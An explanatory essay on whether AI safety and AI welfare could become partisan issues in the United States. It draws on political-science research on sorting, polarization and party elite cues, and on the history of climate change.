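# Will AI safety and AI welfare become partisan issues, and can framing prevent it?

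## What makes an issue partisan

An issue is partisan when supporters of different political parties hold systematically different opinions on it, as with abortion in the United States. It is not yet clear whether artificial intelligence (AI) will become partisan, and the question covers two subjects. The first is the harm that advanced AI systems might do and what governments should do about it. The second is whether the systems could have feelings or interests that matter morally, and whether the law should ever treat them as persons.

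Reports from 2026 suggest that AI divides members of Congress by party more than it divides voters. In May, Political Wire's *One Issue Uniting Democrats and Republicans* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that supporters of both parties shared a growing unease about AI. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published a month later, the journalist Anusha Mathur classified 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive toward AI, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical.

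People who want rules for AI care whether the issue becomes partisan because a law that only one party supports is harder to pass and easier for the next majority to repeal. Many of them fear a repeat of climate change. *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* (Chinn, Hart and Soroka, 2020) found that American newspaper coverage of climate change grew steadily more political and more divided by party over that period. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) similarly warns that a conflict over AI sentience could come to resemble the one over abortion, and could then affect decisions about how to develop and govern AI in general.

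### One electorate, before and after

People use "polarization" for several different changes, and an imaginary electorate helps to tell them apart. The political scientist Morris Fiorina used one of 300 people. Suppose ours has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and a pollster asks whether the government should test powerful AI systems before companies may release them. Each voter answers "yes", "unsure" or "no".

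| | Democrats (yes / unsure / no) | Republicans (yes / unsure / no) | All 100 voters | Partisan gap on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 / 20 / 15 | 15 / 20 / 15 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 0 points |
| After polarization alone | 25 / 0 / 25 | 25 / 0 / 25 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 points |
| After sorting alone | 30 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 60 points |
| After both | 50 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 / 50 | 100 points |

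The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer. After sorting alone, 30 of the 50 Democrats (60 percent) and none of the Republicans say yes, so the gap is 60 points.

Polarization is the movement of opinion toward opposite ends of a scale, while sorting is the alignment of existing opinions with party. If opinion polarizes without sorting, the middle empties and the country splits in half, but a voter's party still doesn't predict their opinion. Sorting widens the gap between the parties even if the national totals stay at 30% on one side, 40% in the middle and 30% on the other, so a newspaper that printed only the totals would miss the change.

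Sorting can happen in more than one way. Fifteen Democrats might change their answer from no to yes while fifteen Republicans change theirs from yes to no. Or those thirty people might keep their opinions and switch parties, which produces the same row of the table. Fiorina adds in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* that sorting also happens more slowly, as older voters die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them. The research Fiorina reviews suggests that people change their opinions more often than their party, though one study of abortion found the reverse.

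Scholars use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *Partisanship and American Political Divide*, a set of teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, notes that scholars broadly agree on what sorting is but disagree about polarization, which some equate with sorting. As a real example of sorting without polarization, the slides use Democrats' and Republicans' answers in 1988 and 2016 to a survey item on whether African Americans should work harder to succeed.

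A gap can also exist when majorities of both parties agree. If 45 of the 50 Democrats and 30 of the 50 Republicans wanted the test, the gap would be 30 points, but a majority of each party would still want it. Lawmakers could pass a bill for the test with support from both parties.

Politicization is the process by which an issue becomes a matter of open dispute between political actors, whether or not voters have divided. Two party leaders could start a loud quarrel over AI testing, and all 100 voters in the table might still answer as they did the week before. *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (Hart, Chinn and Soroka, 2020) uses the word more broadly. It measures politicization by how often news stories mention politicians, so coverage of leaders working together against a danger counts too. By this measure, newspaper coverage of the pandemic became markedly more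 politicized in one week, between March 6 and March 13, 2020, while coverage of global warming took many years to do so.

Salience is how much weight voters give an issue compared with others. If 5 of the 100 voters say AI will affect their vote, and 40 say so a year later, salience has risen eightfold, even if no one has changed their mind about testing.

Issue ownership means that voters link an issue with one party and trust that party more to deal with it. The usual survey question, which the political scientist John Petrocik used in 1996, asks which party the respondent trusts "to do a better job" on a list of issues. In the invented electorate, trust might start at 40 voters for the Democrats, 40 for the Republicans and 20 for neither, then move to 55, 30 and 15, again with the answers on testing unchanged. *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Tresch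 and Lefevere, 2015) notes that such questions measure perceived competence, which is distinct from association. A voter may think of the Democrats whenever data centers come up and still believe that Republicans would handle them better. As of September 2026, neither party clearly owned AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a near-tie, and a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

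### Leaders and voters

Political leaders often divide over an issue well before voters do, and sometimes voters don't follow. Delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge on abortion even before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades to divide in the same way, as Fiorina shows from a survey that has asked the same question since the 1970s. It lists six circumstances in which a woman might seek an abortion and asks in which it should be legal. The public's average answer stayed near four circumstances throughout, but the averages for Democrats and Republicans diverged after 1992. Something similar may hold in Europe. *The Politicization of European Integration* finds that the most convincing evidence of conflict over the European Union comes from studies of parties, interest groups and the media, and that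 the evidence about citizens is much more ambiguous.

Voters can also split by party while their representatives vote together. Parties draw their supporters from different age groups, regions and occupations, and these groups may react differently to a new technology before hearing from any politician. NOTUS counts a handful of AI measures that passed or failed by margins like 99–1, and the House voted 409–2 for the Take It Down Act, which blocks the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Such votes are consistent with any row of the table above because they record only what lawmakers did. Finding out which row applies would require a survey.

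### Safety, welfare and personhood

AI safety is work and policy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. AI welfare is concern for the interests AI systems would have if they could feel or otherwise mattered morally. AI personhood is a legal status that would let an AI system hold rights or duties in its own name, much as a corporation can own property and be sued.

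Corporations are legal persons, though nobody thinks they suffer. A lawyer might likewise favor a limited form of personhood for AI so that victims have someone to sue, without any interest in AI welfare. Conversely, a person could want AI to be treated as dogs are in most countries, where cruelty to them is illegal but they can't sign contracts. The psychologist Lucius Caviola's essay *AI rights will divide us* treats protection from harm, autonomy and the right to vote separately. It argues that granting too few rights could lead to immense suffering, but that granting them also carries dangers. Anyone who worries mainly about losing control of AI has a reason to take those dangers seriously, since a system with a right to continued existence would be harder to shut down.

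Welfare and safety can also lead to the same policy. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes a scenario in which some people accept that AI systems are conscious and conclude that governments should ban them. A ban would also satisfy many people who have never considered whether machines have feelings. Because these views can combine in so many ways, there is no reason to expect the parties to divide the same way on all three subjects.

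Several writers expect a deep social division over AI welfare. Undark (2025) quoted the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who foresees "huge social ruptures" between people who think others are exploiting AI and people who think the first group is deluded. Caviola's later paper, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, argues that opinion will not converge. But a country can be split over an issue with a partisan gap of zero, as in the second row of the table. AI welfare would become partisan only if each camp became attached to a party, and it is not obvious which camp would go with which party. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that the political left might eventually take up the cause of digital minds, but might hesitate at first because it distrusts the technology industry that makes them.

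### The prediction in four premises

The prediction that AI will become a partisan issue, whatever language people use about it, depends on four premises:

1. Party leaders have reasons to take opposite sides on AI.
2. Voters learn which side is their party's.
3. Voters then follow their party.
4. No choice of words can stop this.

Party leaders may divide over AI because of what their parties already stand for. In a forecast published in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier saw Republicans casting doubt on regulation and Democrats stressing consumer protection and the concentration of corporate power, in line with each party's history on technology. Political ambition can also divide them. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential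 candidates were talking much more about technology, an issue both parties had once thought either could win.

Other incentives discourage the parties from taking opposite sides on AI. AI companies are spending heavily on elections, which gives some Democrats a motive for caution. Republican politicians such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida have voters who are uneasy about AI, though the president is not. In *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (March 2026), Sanders and Schneier thought that candidates of either party could still run as opponents of AI. The premise that the parties will divide over AI would look weak if leaders of both kept sponsoring the same bills as elections approached, or if disagreements within each party stayed larger than those between them.

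Voters cannot follow a position they have never heard of. Researchers can check whether voters know the parties' positions by asking them to place each party on a scale from strict regulation of AI to none. If most people guessed, and were still guessing after a full campaign in which leaders had disagreed openly, the prediction that voters will follow their parties would fail at this step. In September 2026, Rothschild described positions on AI as shifting so often that voters had difficulty telling what either party planned. But that describes only one month, and voters can learn quickly during a presidential campaign.

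The claim that voters follow their party's lead relies on the theory of elite cues. An elite cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters may use instead of studying the issue themselves. The most direct evidence against the claim would be that voters who know their party's position on AI disagree with it as often as voters who don't know it, since the cue would then not be affecting their views.

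Saunders gives a rival account of sorting in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, arguing that party leaders of the 1970s to the 1990s did not change voters' positions but made their own clear enough for voters to see which party suited them. On that account, a partisan gap on AI might still open, but partly because worried Republicans leave the party, whereas the premise is that they stop worrying. Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly can distinguish the two explanations. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) find that only some partisans have polarized, and that those who did moved across whole areas of policy at once. If such voters come to see AI safety as one more regulation of business, they may need very little prompting from party leaders to take a partisan position on it.

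The last premise concerns framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that stresses some considerations over others. One proposed remedy is readiness framing, which presents an issue as a possibility to prepare for, without asking people to agree on whether or when it will happen. Because the premise is that no choice of words will work, a single good counterexample would refute it. An experiment might provide one by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same AI policy and finding that one description narrows the partisan gap. The result would count for much only if the effect lasted for months and persisted after participants heard their own leaders take opposite sides. A description that raised support by ten points in both parties would help campaigners but leave the gap unchanged. The weaker premise that words can delay division but not prevent it is easier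 to defend, and a delay could still be long enough to pass a law.

Someone who gives each of this argument's four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together about a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is the probability that an issue becomes partisan by this route, but voters could also divide by party on their own, for reasons of age or occupation, and leaders could follow them.

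### Preemption and the American evidence

Preemption is federal action that stops US states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. For example, a House draft from June 2026 would have required large developers to address "catastrophic" risks and barred state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

Votes on preemption don't clearly show lawmakers' views on AI, because a lawmaker may oppose preemption out of fear of AI or to protect states' powers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, and a Democratic one, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. President Trump had already acted alone in December 2025, ordering federal officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold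 money from them. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI more than before.

The contest between two dominant parties is one reason most of the evidence on AI and partisanship is American. The fifty state legislatures produce many bills and recorded votes, pollsters routinely report results for Democrats and Republicans separately, and the partisan gap can be expressed as a single number. In countries with proportional elections, several parties usually compete and often govern in coalition, so a voter who dislikes one party's position on AI has more than one alternative. Findings about Democrats and Republicans may not apply in those countries.

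## How party leaders move their voters' opinions

Most research on elite cues starts from a model in political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller wanted to explain how people form opinions on matters outside their own experience, such as a distant war. AI regulation is such a matter for most voters.

### Receive, accept, sample

The model has three steps. A person first receives a message, meaning that it reaches them and they understand it. They then accept or reject it. If they accept it, they add a "consideration" to their memory, which Zaller's chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* defines as any reason that might lead someone to take one side of a political issue. When a pollster asks a question, the person samples the considerations that come to mind most easily and answers with their average, according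 to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

The same person can therefore give different answers in different weeks without lying. Someone who has just read about a chatbot giving dangerous advice may support government tests of AI, then oppose them a week later after talking to a cousin who runs a software company. Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, writes that attitudes in the usual sense do not exist within the model. A lasting change of opinion is a change in the balance of considerations stored in a person's memory.

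People who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it, but they are also better at rejecting messages from the other side. The teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that people resist an argument that conflicts with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict. For example, a Republican who doesn't know that a proposal comes from Democrats has no partisan reason to reject it.

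Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives Zaller's model of opinion change as a product of two probabilities:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The second term is the chance that a person accepts a message, given that they have received it.

Suppose Democratic leaders begin calling for government tests of AI systems and Republican leaders begin opposing them just as loudly. In Zaller's illustration, an attentive person has a 90 percent chance of receiving a message and an inattentive person has a 10 percent chance. The acceptance rates that follow are invented. Attentive voters know which side a speaker is on, so they accept 80 percent of what they hear from their own leaders and 10 percent of what they hear from the other party's. Inattentive voters often don't know, so they accept 60 percent and 40 percent.

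| Voter | Chance of gaining a reason to support tests | Chance of gaining a reason to oppose tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive Democrat | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
| Attentive Republican | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |
| Inattentive Democrat | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% |
| Inattentive Republican | 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% | 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% |

In the model, attentive Democrats are 63 points more likely than attentive Republicans to pick up a new reason for supporting tests. Among inattentive voters the gap is 2 points, too small for an ordinary poll to detect. If the dispute became so prominent that inattentive voters received 70 percent of the messages, their gap would grow to 14 points (42 percent against 28), and it would grow further as they learned which party held which position. The model therefore predicts that attentive partisans divide first and that everyone else follows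 later, if at all.

When leaders agree, attentive voters in both parties move in the same direction. In the summer of 1971, President Nixon, a Republican, unexpectedly imposed wage and price controls, and commentators across the political spectrum approved. Researchers at Columbia University were surveying political activists at the time. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) reports that support for controls among Republican activists jumped from 37 to 82 percent almost overnight. Democratic activists had already tended to favor controls, so the announcement brought the two groups closer together on this issue. The public as a whole, which was paying less attention, moved by about 10 points.

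### How well the model holds up

Surveys often find the widest partisan gaps among the best-informed voters. That fits the model, but it could also happen if informed people reached different conclusions on their own. The Vietnam War offers a better test. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) argues that the case for the war was prominent enough to reach both groups, while the newer case against it reached mainly the most attentive. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if they had been reasoning independently.

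The federal budget deficit is a simpler example. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it a very important problem in December 2007, when George W. Bush was president, but Republicans were more likely to in December 2011, when Barack Obama was. In graphs that Zaller reproduces from the political scientist Michael Tesler, both the gap and its reversal are largest among the best informed.

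Enns casts doubt on the idea that attentive people change their views first. He argues that people respond to the proportion of messages on each side, and that this proportion is often the same for everyone. If the news carries 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones, a person who takes in nine-tenths of them gets 18 and 9, and a person who takes in one-tenth gets 2 and 1, so both hear two liberal messages for every conservative one. Enns found that the most and least informed Americans changed their views on Vietnam and on defense spending at the same time and in the same direction. But his argument challenges only the part of the model about which messages people receive, not the part about which ones they accept. In the example above, attentive Democrats still accept eight reasons for testing to every one against, while inattentive Democrats accept three for every two.

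A test of that half of Zaller's model also contradicted it. The 1988 Canadian election was fought almost entirely over a proposed free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and both main opposition parties opposed. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) used a survey of 3,609 voters spread over the 47 days of the campaign. Attentive voters knew more about where the parties stood. 65 percent of the most aware third could place them correctly on ties with the United States, against 30 percent of the least aware third. But among voters who knew the parties' positions, the most aware were no more likely than others to take their own side's position. Among those inclined against the agreement, the estimated chance of opposing it rose over the campaign by 59 points for the least aware and 43 points for the most aware.

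Inattentive voters may slow partisan division only temporarily, because they may not have heard their party leaders' positions yet. In Canada, a single prominent campaign was enough to change the opinions of those who heard it.

### Changing the label on a policy

Experiments can separate the effect of a party cue from the effect of other news. Geoffrey Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave students news articles describing a generous or a stringent welfare program and varied which party supported it. In four studies, the students' views depended almost entirely on their party's position, which outweighed both the program's content and their own ideology. The samples were small, with 28 to 79 students per study, and Cohen chose only strong partisans, so the result is probably close to the upper limit of a party label's effect.

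During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump took both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, which made a broader test possible. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could truthfully attribute either kind of position to him. Some respondents read that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 before giving their own view, while a control group answered with no mention of him (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology?*). Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to accept his position, whether it was liberal or conservative.

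A later survey repeated the experiment on 20 issues, and the online supplement to *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* gives the results by party. Each party's score is the percentage of its members choosing the liberal position minus the percentage choosing the conservative one. When Republicans read that Trump held the liberal position, their score rose by 24 points, equivalent to 12 in every 100 switching sides. When they read that he held the conservative position, it fell by 15 points. Democrats' score moved by 2 points or less in either case.

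In their original study, Barber and Pope report that people with little political knowledge were especially likely to accept the Trump cue. This seems to conflict with Zaller's model, in which attentive people respond most. The conflict may arise because an experiment skips the reception step by showing the cue to people who would never otherwise have seen it. Well-informed Republicans may also have absorbed their party's position long before the survey began. The later survey only partly supports this explanation, because greater knowledge weakened the effect of the conservative cue but not of the liberal one.

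Voters' opinions depend on how far apart the parties seem, as well as on the parties' positions. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, gave people strong and weak arguments about offshore drilling and about legal status for immigrants who had arrived as children. When participants read that the parties were close together, or read nothing about parties, they tended to side with the stronger argument. When they read that the parties were far apart, they sided with their own party even against a stronger argument, and felt more confident in their opinion afterward. If the same holds for AI, a good argument for testing would persuade fewer voters once they saw the issue as a fight between the parties, even if neither party had changed its position.

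### Voters outside the laboratory

When a party reverses its position, researchers can observe whether its supporters follow. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) interviewed the same Danes five times around two such reversals, on unemployment benefits and early retirement. Supporters of the parties that switched changed their own opinions quickly and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their previous views. Nemčok and colleagues (2025) conclude from a similar natural experiment that voters who adapt in this way are less motivated to punish their party at the next election. A party that changed its position on AI might therefore lose few votes.

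Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) compared interviews with the same US voters before and after an issue became prominent in a campaign. Voters mostly adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred, and seldom switched to the candidate who already agreed with them. Zaller calls this perhaps the strongest evidence yet that presidents and candidates can persuade their supporters to adopt their positions on major issues.

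Abortion shows the limits of party leaders' influence. Zaller describes how people responded, using a study that followed the same individuals as the parties divided on the issue. Well-informed partisans who cared little about abortion brought their views into line with their party's. Among well-informed partisans who cared a great deal, some changed their views and others changed parties. Less informed people showed no consistent movement. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that women, who on average knew and cared more about the issue, were more likely than men to change their party instead of their opinion. Voters who already fear losing control of AI, or losing their jobs to it, may likewise be the hardest for their leaders to persuade.

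Voters also influence leaders. Zaller now thinks his 1992 book paid too little attention to this. In 1963 President Kennedy privately believed that the United States couldn't hold on in Vietnam, but he didn't try to persuade voters of this because he thought they would reject him if he let it fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no strong commitment to Vietnam. Kennedy was worried about what Zaller, borrowing a term from the political scientist V. O. Key, calls latent opinion, which is what voters will think later, once a policy has had its effects and the opposition has attacked it. Similarly, a Republican leader who privately favored light regulation might hesitate to argue for it in public for fear of being blamed for a future AI disaster, and voters would then never receive the cue.

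### Following, learning and loyalty

A changed survey answer doesn't show why the voter changed it. For example, a Republican might support a bill on AI testing until Republican senators come out against it.

The voter may trust the senators' judgment and adopt their position. Or the voter may infer from Republican opposition that the bill would burden businesses in ways the pollster didn't mention. A voter who dislikes such burdens would have opposed the bill anyway after reading it. The voter may also still like the bill privately but, out of loyalty, tell the pollster what a good Republican is supposed to think.

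In Cohen's final study, knowing which party supported the welfare program changed what students assumed about the facts of the policy and its moral meaning, which resembles learning. According to Cohen's abstract, the students denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it had influenced other people. Learning is a less convincing explanation for the Trump experiments. Respondents who are asked about raising the minimum wage above $10 already know what the policy is, and Trump's support for it adds very little information about what it would do.

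The voters Lenz studied may have followed their candidate out of loyalty. They adopted the candidate's position but gave it little weight when deciding how to vote, or as Zaller puts it, "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Zaller cautions that this finding comes from a few cases over short periods, and that people may come to hold such opinions more deeply with time. If loyalty produced most of a partisan gap in polls about an AI bill, the gap could appear suddenly without changing how anyone voted, and it might disappear just as suddenly if the party's leaders changed their minds. If voters were instead learning about the bill from their leaders, an accurate description of it would close much of the gap.

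### How strong the cues are

Researchers disagree about how often party cues outweigh other considerations, and the answer depends partly on what else people know. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, described changes to a health care program in some detail and varied both the changes and the parties' positions on them. The content of the policy affected people's opinions at least as much as the cues did. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports a similar result from the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that clear information about a policy made people rely less on their party, while encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. Most voters never get a clear description of a bill, and those who do often get it from a politician.

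Voters can also weigh what they know about a candidate against a leader's endorsement. In *Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* (2024), Republicans gave more weight to a candidate's policies than to Trump's endorsement. The endorsement still mattered when the candidate's policies were unusual for the party.

The size of the effect also varies by issue. *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (Tappin, 2023) tested cues on 34 American policy issues and reanalyzed earlier data. Differences between issues alone could account for perhaps one-third to two-thirds of the variation in effect size between published studies. An estimate from the minimum wage, or an average over many issues, is therefore a poor guide to the effect on AI testing.

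People who care about an issue are sometimes harder to move. In the 20-issue survey, respondents first said how much they cared about each issue. When they then read that Trump held the liberal position, those who cared least moved about 16 points toward it and those who cared most moved about 6, according to the supplement. There was no clear difference of this kind when they read that he held the conservative position, so rising concern about AI may not protect voters' opinions from partisan cues.

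A party's opposition to a policy may move its voters more than its support does. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, ran two experiments on an imaginary trade agreement. Support fell when people read that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party favored it, but rose little when they read that their own party favored it. Ma and Miles suggest that these negative signals make people worry about who will lose from trade. They found no similar effect for policies on taxes or youth employment. An earlier experiment they discuss, on a proposed trade agreement in Spain and Germany, found that learning a distrusted party's position lowered support even when that party opposed the agreement.

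These results seem to conflict with the Trump experiments, in which Democrats hardly reacted to his positions. Familiarity could explain the difference. Most Democrats already have an opinion on gun checks or the minimum wage, but people may know little about an imaginary treaty beyond the other party's support for it. An AI bill resembles the treaty because it is technical, new to most people and might threaten some jobs. If voters also respond to it as they did to the treaty, one prominent opponent could reduce support within their own party by more than a sponsor from that party could restore.

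### What is known about cues on AI

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly varied which party supports an AI policy and measured how voters respond. The claim that voters will follow their leaders on AI is an inference from other issues.

Two recent studies come close to testing whether party leaders move voters' opinions on AI. The registry entry for *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* describes an online experiment that ran from August to November 2026. It asked some participants to think about an identity, such as their economic identity, before dividing $100 among organizations that deal with different effects of AI. That could show which identities people bring to the subject, but the treatments do not include a party's endorsement. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports a poll that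 asked voters whether they agreed with statements by well-known figures. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Since the statements differ in content as well as in speaker, the percentages can't show how much the speaker mattered.

Between 2019 and 2022, state legislatures considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How new issues become polarized*, attribute the parties' cooperation in those years partly to the lack of established partisan cues. If they are right, that cooperation does not show that AI is immune to partisanship.

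For now, the conditions that make cues powerful mostly hold for AI, since voters know few details of the bills and the issue is still new. But Republican voters are getting conflicting cues, because Trump and governors such as Ron DeSantis disagree about state regulation. Trump probably has more influence. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarizes a randomized poll in which his endorsement of a bill moved his supporters more than endorsements from Republican lawmakers did, on some measures more than twice as much.

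One shift in opinion about AI already looks like the reversal on the deficit. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Cues from party leaders could have caused the change, but Democrats could also have been reacting to who was running the government, without having heard any politician talk about AI.

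## Technical issues that divided the parties and ones that did not

American voters have faced technical dangers before that few of them could judge for themselves. Climate change and Covid-19 divided the parties, but ozone depletion, genetically modified food and nanotechnology mostly did not. Of two similar vaccines, one set off a political fight and the other became routine. If party leaders' cues explain the difference, leaders should have split before voters did on the issues that divided the parties, and agreed or stayed quiet on the others.

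### Climate change from 1988 to 2026

Global warming became a national issue in 1988, when the climate scientist James Hansen told the Senate during a severe drought that warming had begun and that human activity was a major contributor (Dunlap and McCright, *The Climate Change Denial Campaign*). In a 1989 Gallup poll, 67 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said they worried about global warming a great deal or a fair amount.

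Both parties had supported environmental protection for decades. President Nixon signed major environmental laws that a Democratic Congress had passed. Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views* (2008), reports that from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s Democrats were typically only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on the environment. Members of Congress were further apart, and Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, notes that their votes on environmental bills had always split along party lines.

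Guber used Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 in which people rated how much they worried about the same six problems, including global warming, air pollution and the loss of rainforests. Each person's answers add up to a worry score from 0 to 18. In 1990, a liberal Democrat scored only about 1 point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, income, education, race and gender. The difference was about 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. It grew on all six problems, but most on global warming.

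Organized opposition to climate policy began well before most of that change. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap 2011) traces it to the early 1990s, when conservative foundations and think tanks, some with money from oil and coal companies, began to dispute the evidence for warming. They were reacting to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and the regulation that might follow. *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap 2000) examines the movement's arguments that warming was not a problem. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders gave a platform to the few scientists who agreed with the movement.

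In the fall of 1997, President Clinton campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, surveyed 688 adults just before the campaign and another 725 just after it. National opinion hardly changed. But the share of strong Democrats who thought the world had been warming rose from 73 to 87 percent, while the share of strong Republicans who thought so went from 68 to 69 percent. The gap grew from 5 points to 18. Large majorities on both sides still wanted action, and after the campaign 80 percent of strong Republicans thought the government should limit air pollution by businesses.

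Gallup has asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The figures below for 1997 and 2008 come from Dunlap, those for 2001 and 2010 from McCright and Dunlap, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

| Year | Democrats saying "already begun" | Republicans saying "already begun" | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 point (Republicans higher) |
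| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Guber dates the first pair of figures to 1998. If that is right, the Kyoto debate had less effect on ordinary Democrats and Republicans than on the strong partisans Krosnick and colleagues compared.

The Democratic share rose by 36 points over the whole period and the Republican share fell by 19, so Democrats account for about two-thirds of the widening, and for nearly all of it since 2010. Most research on the climate divide tries to explain Republican doubt, which accounts for the smaller part of the change on this question. Republicans moved more on the cause of warming. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity fell from 52 to 28 percent between 2001 and 2026, while the share of Democrats who did rose from 72 to 90 percent.

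Another survey from March 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), found a similar divide among 3,524 adults. According to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), 75 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans chose human activity as the main cause of warming. Both figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because Pew also let people answer that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they weren't sure.

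### Did leaders lead or follow?

The main explanations all give political leaders a large part in this history but differ on which leaders mattered. They also share the difficulty that politicians read polls, so a senator who attacks climate science may be creating doubt among Republican voters or responding to it.

McCright and Dunlap (2003) argue in *Defeating Kyoto* that the conservative movement was a major reason the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In their account, a treaty on emissions threatened free markets, property rights and national sovereignty, so conservatives and their allies in industry attacked the science that made a treaty seem necessary. Journalists' habit of quoting both sides then gave a few dissenting scientists more attention than their standing among their peers warranted.

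Their main evidence that voters followed leaders is the order of events. Think tanks and Republicans in Congress had taken their positions by the mid-1990s, and voters divided later. The 2011 study also draws on ten annual Gallup surveys, in which 79 percent of Democrats with a college degree said the effects of warming had begun, compared with 59 percent of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45 and 40 percent. Only 37 percent of Republicans who said they understood the issue very well believed the effects had begun, compared with 44 percent of other Republicans. Zaller's model predicts something like this, because attentive people hear more from their own side. But the surveys did not record what leaders said, so the study infers their influence without testing it. The study also describes voters influencing politicians, since by 2010 party activists had made skepticism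 about climate change a test that Republican candidates had to pass.

One of Dunlap's results fits this account poorly. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed in global warming rose from 39 to 56 percent, while the share who thought it had begun fell. If the movement had changed voters' minds mainly by hiding how far scientists agreed, belief in that agreement should have fallen too. It might have risen further without the movement's efforts, but a survey can't show whether it would have.

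In *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), the sociologist Robert Brulle, with Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, combined many polls into a measure of public concern from 2002 to 2010 and used statistics to try to separate the possible causes of its changes. The state of the economy and cues from political leaders had the largest effects. News coverage also mattered, but the amount of coverage depended largely on the economy and what leaders were doing. Publishing scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

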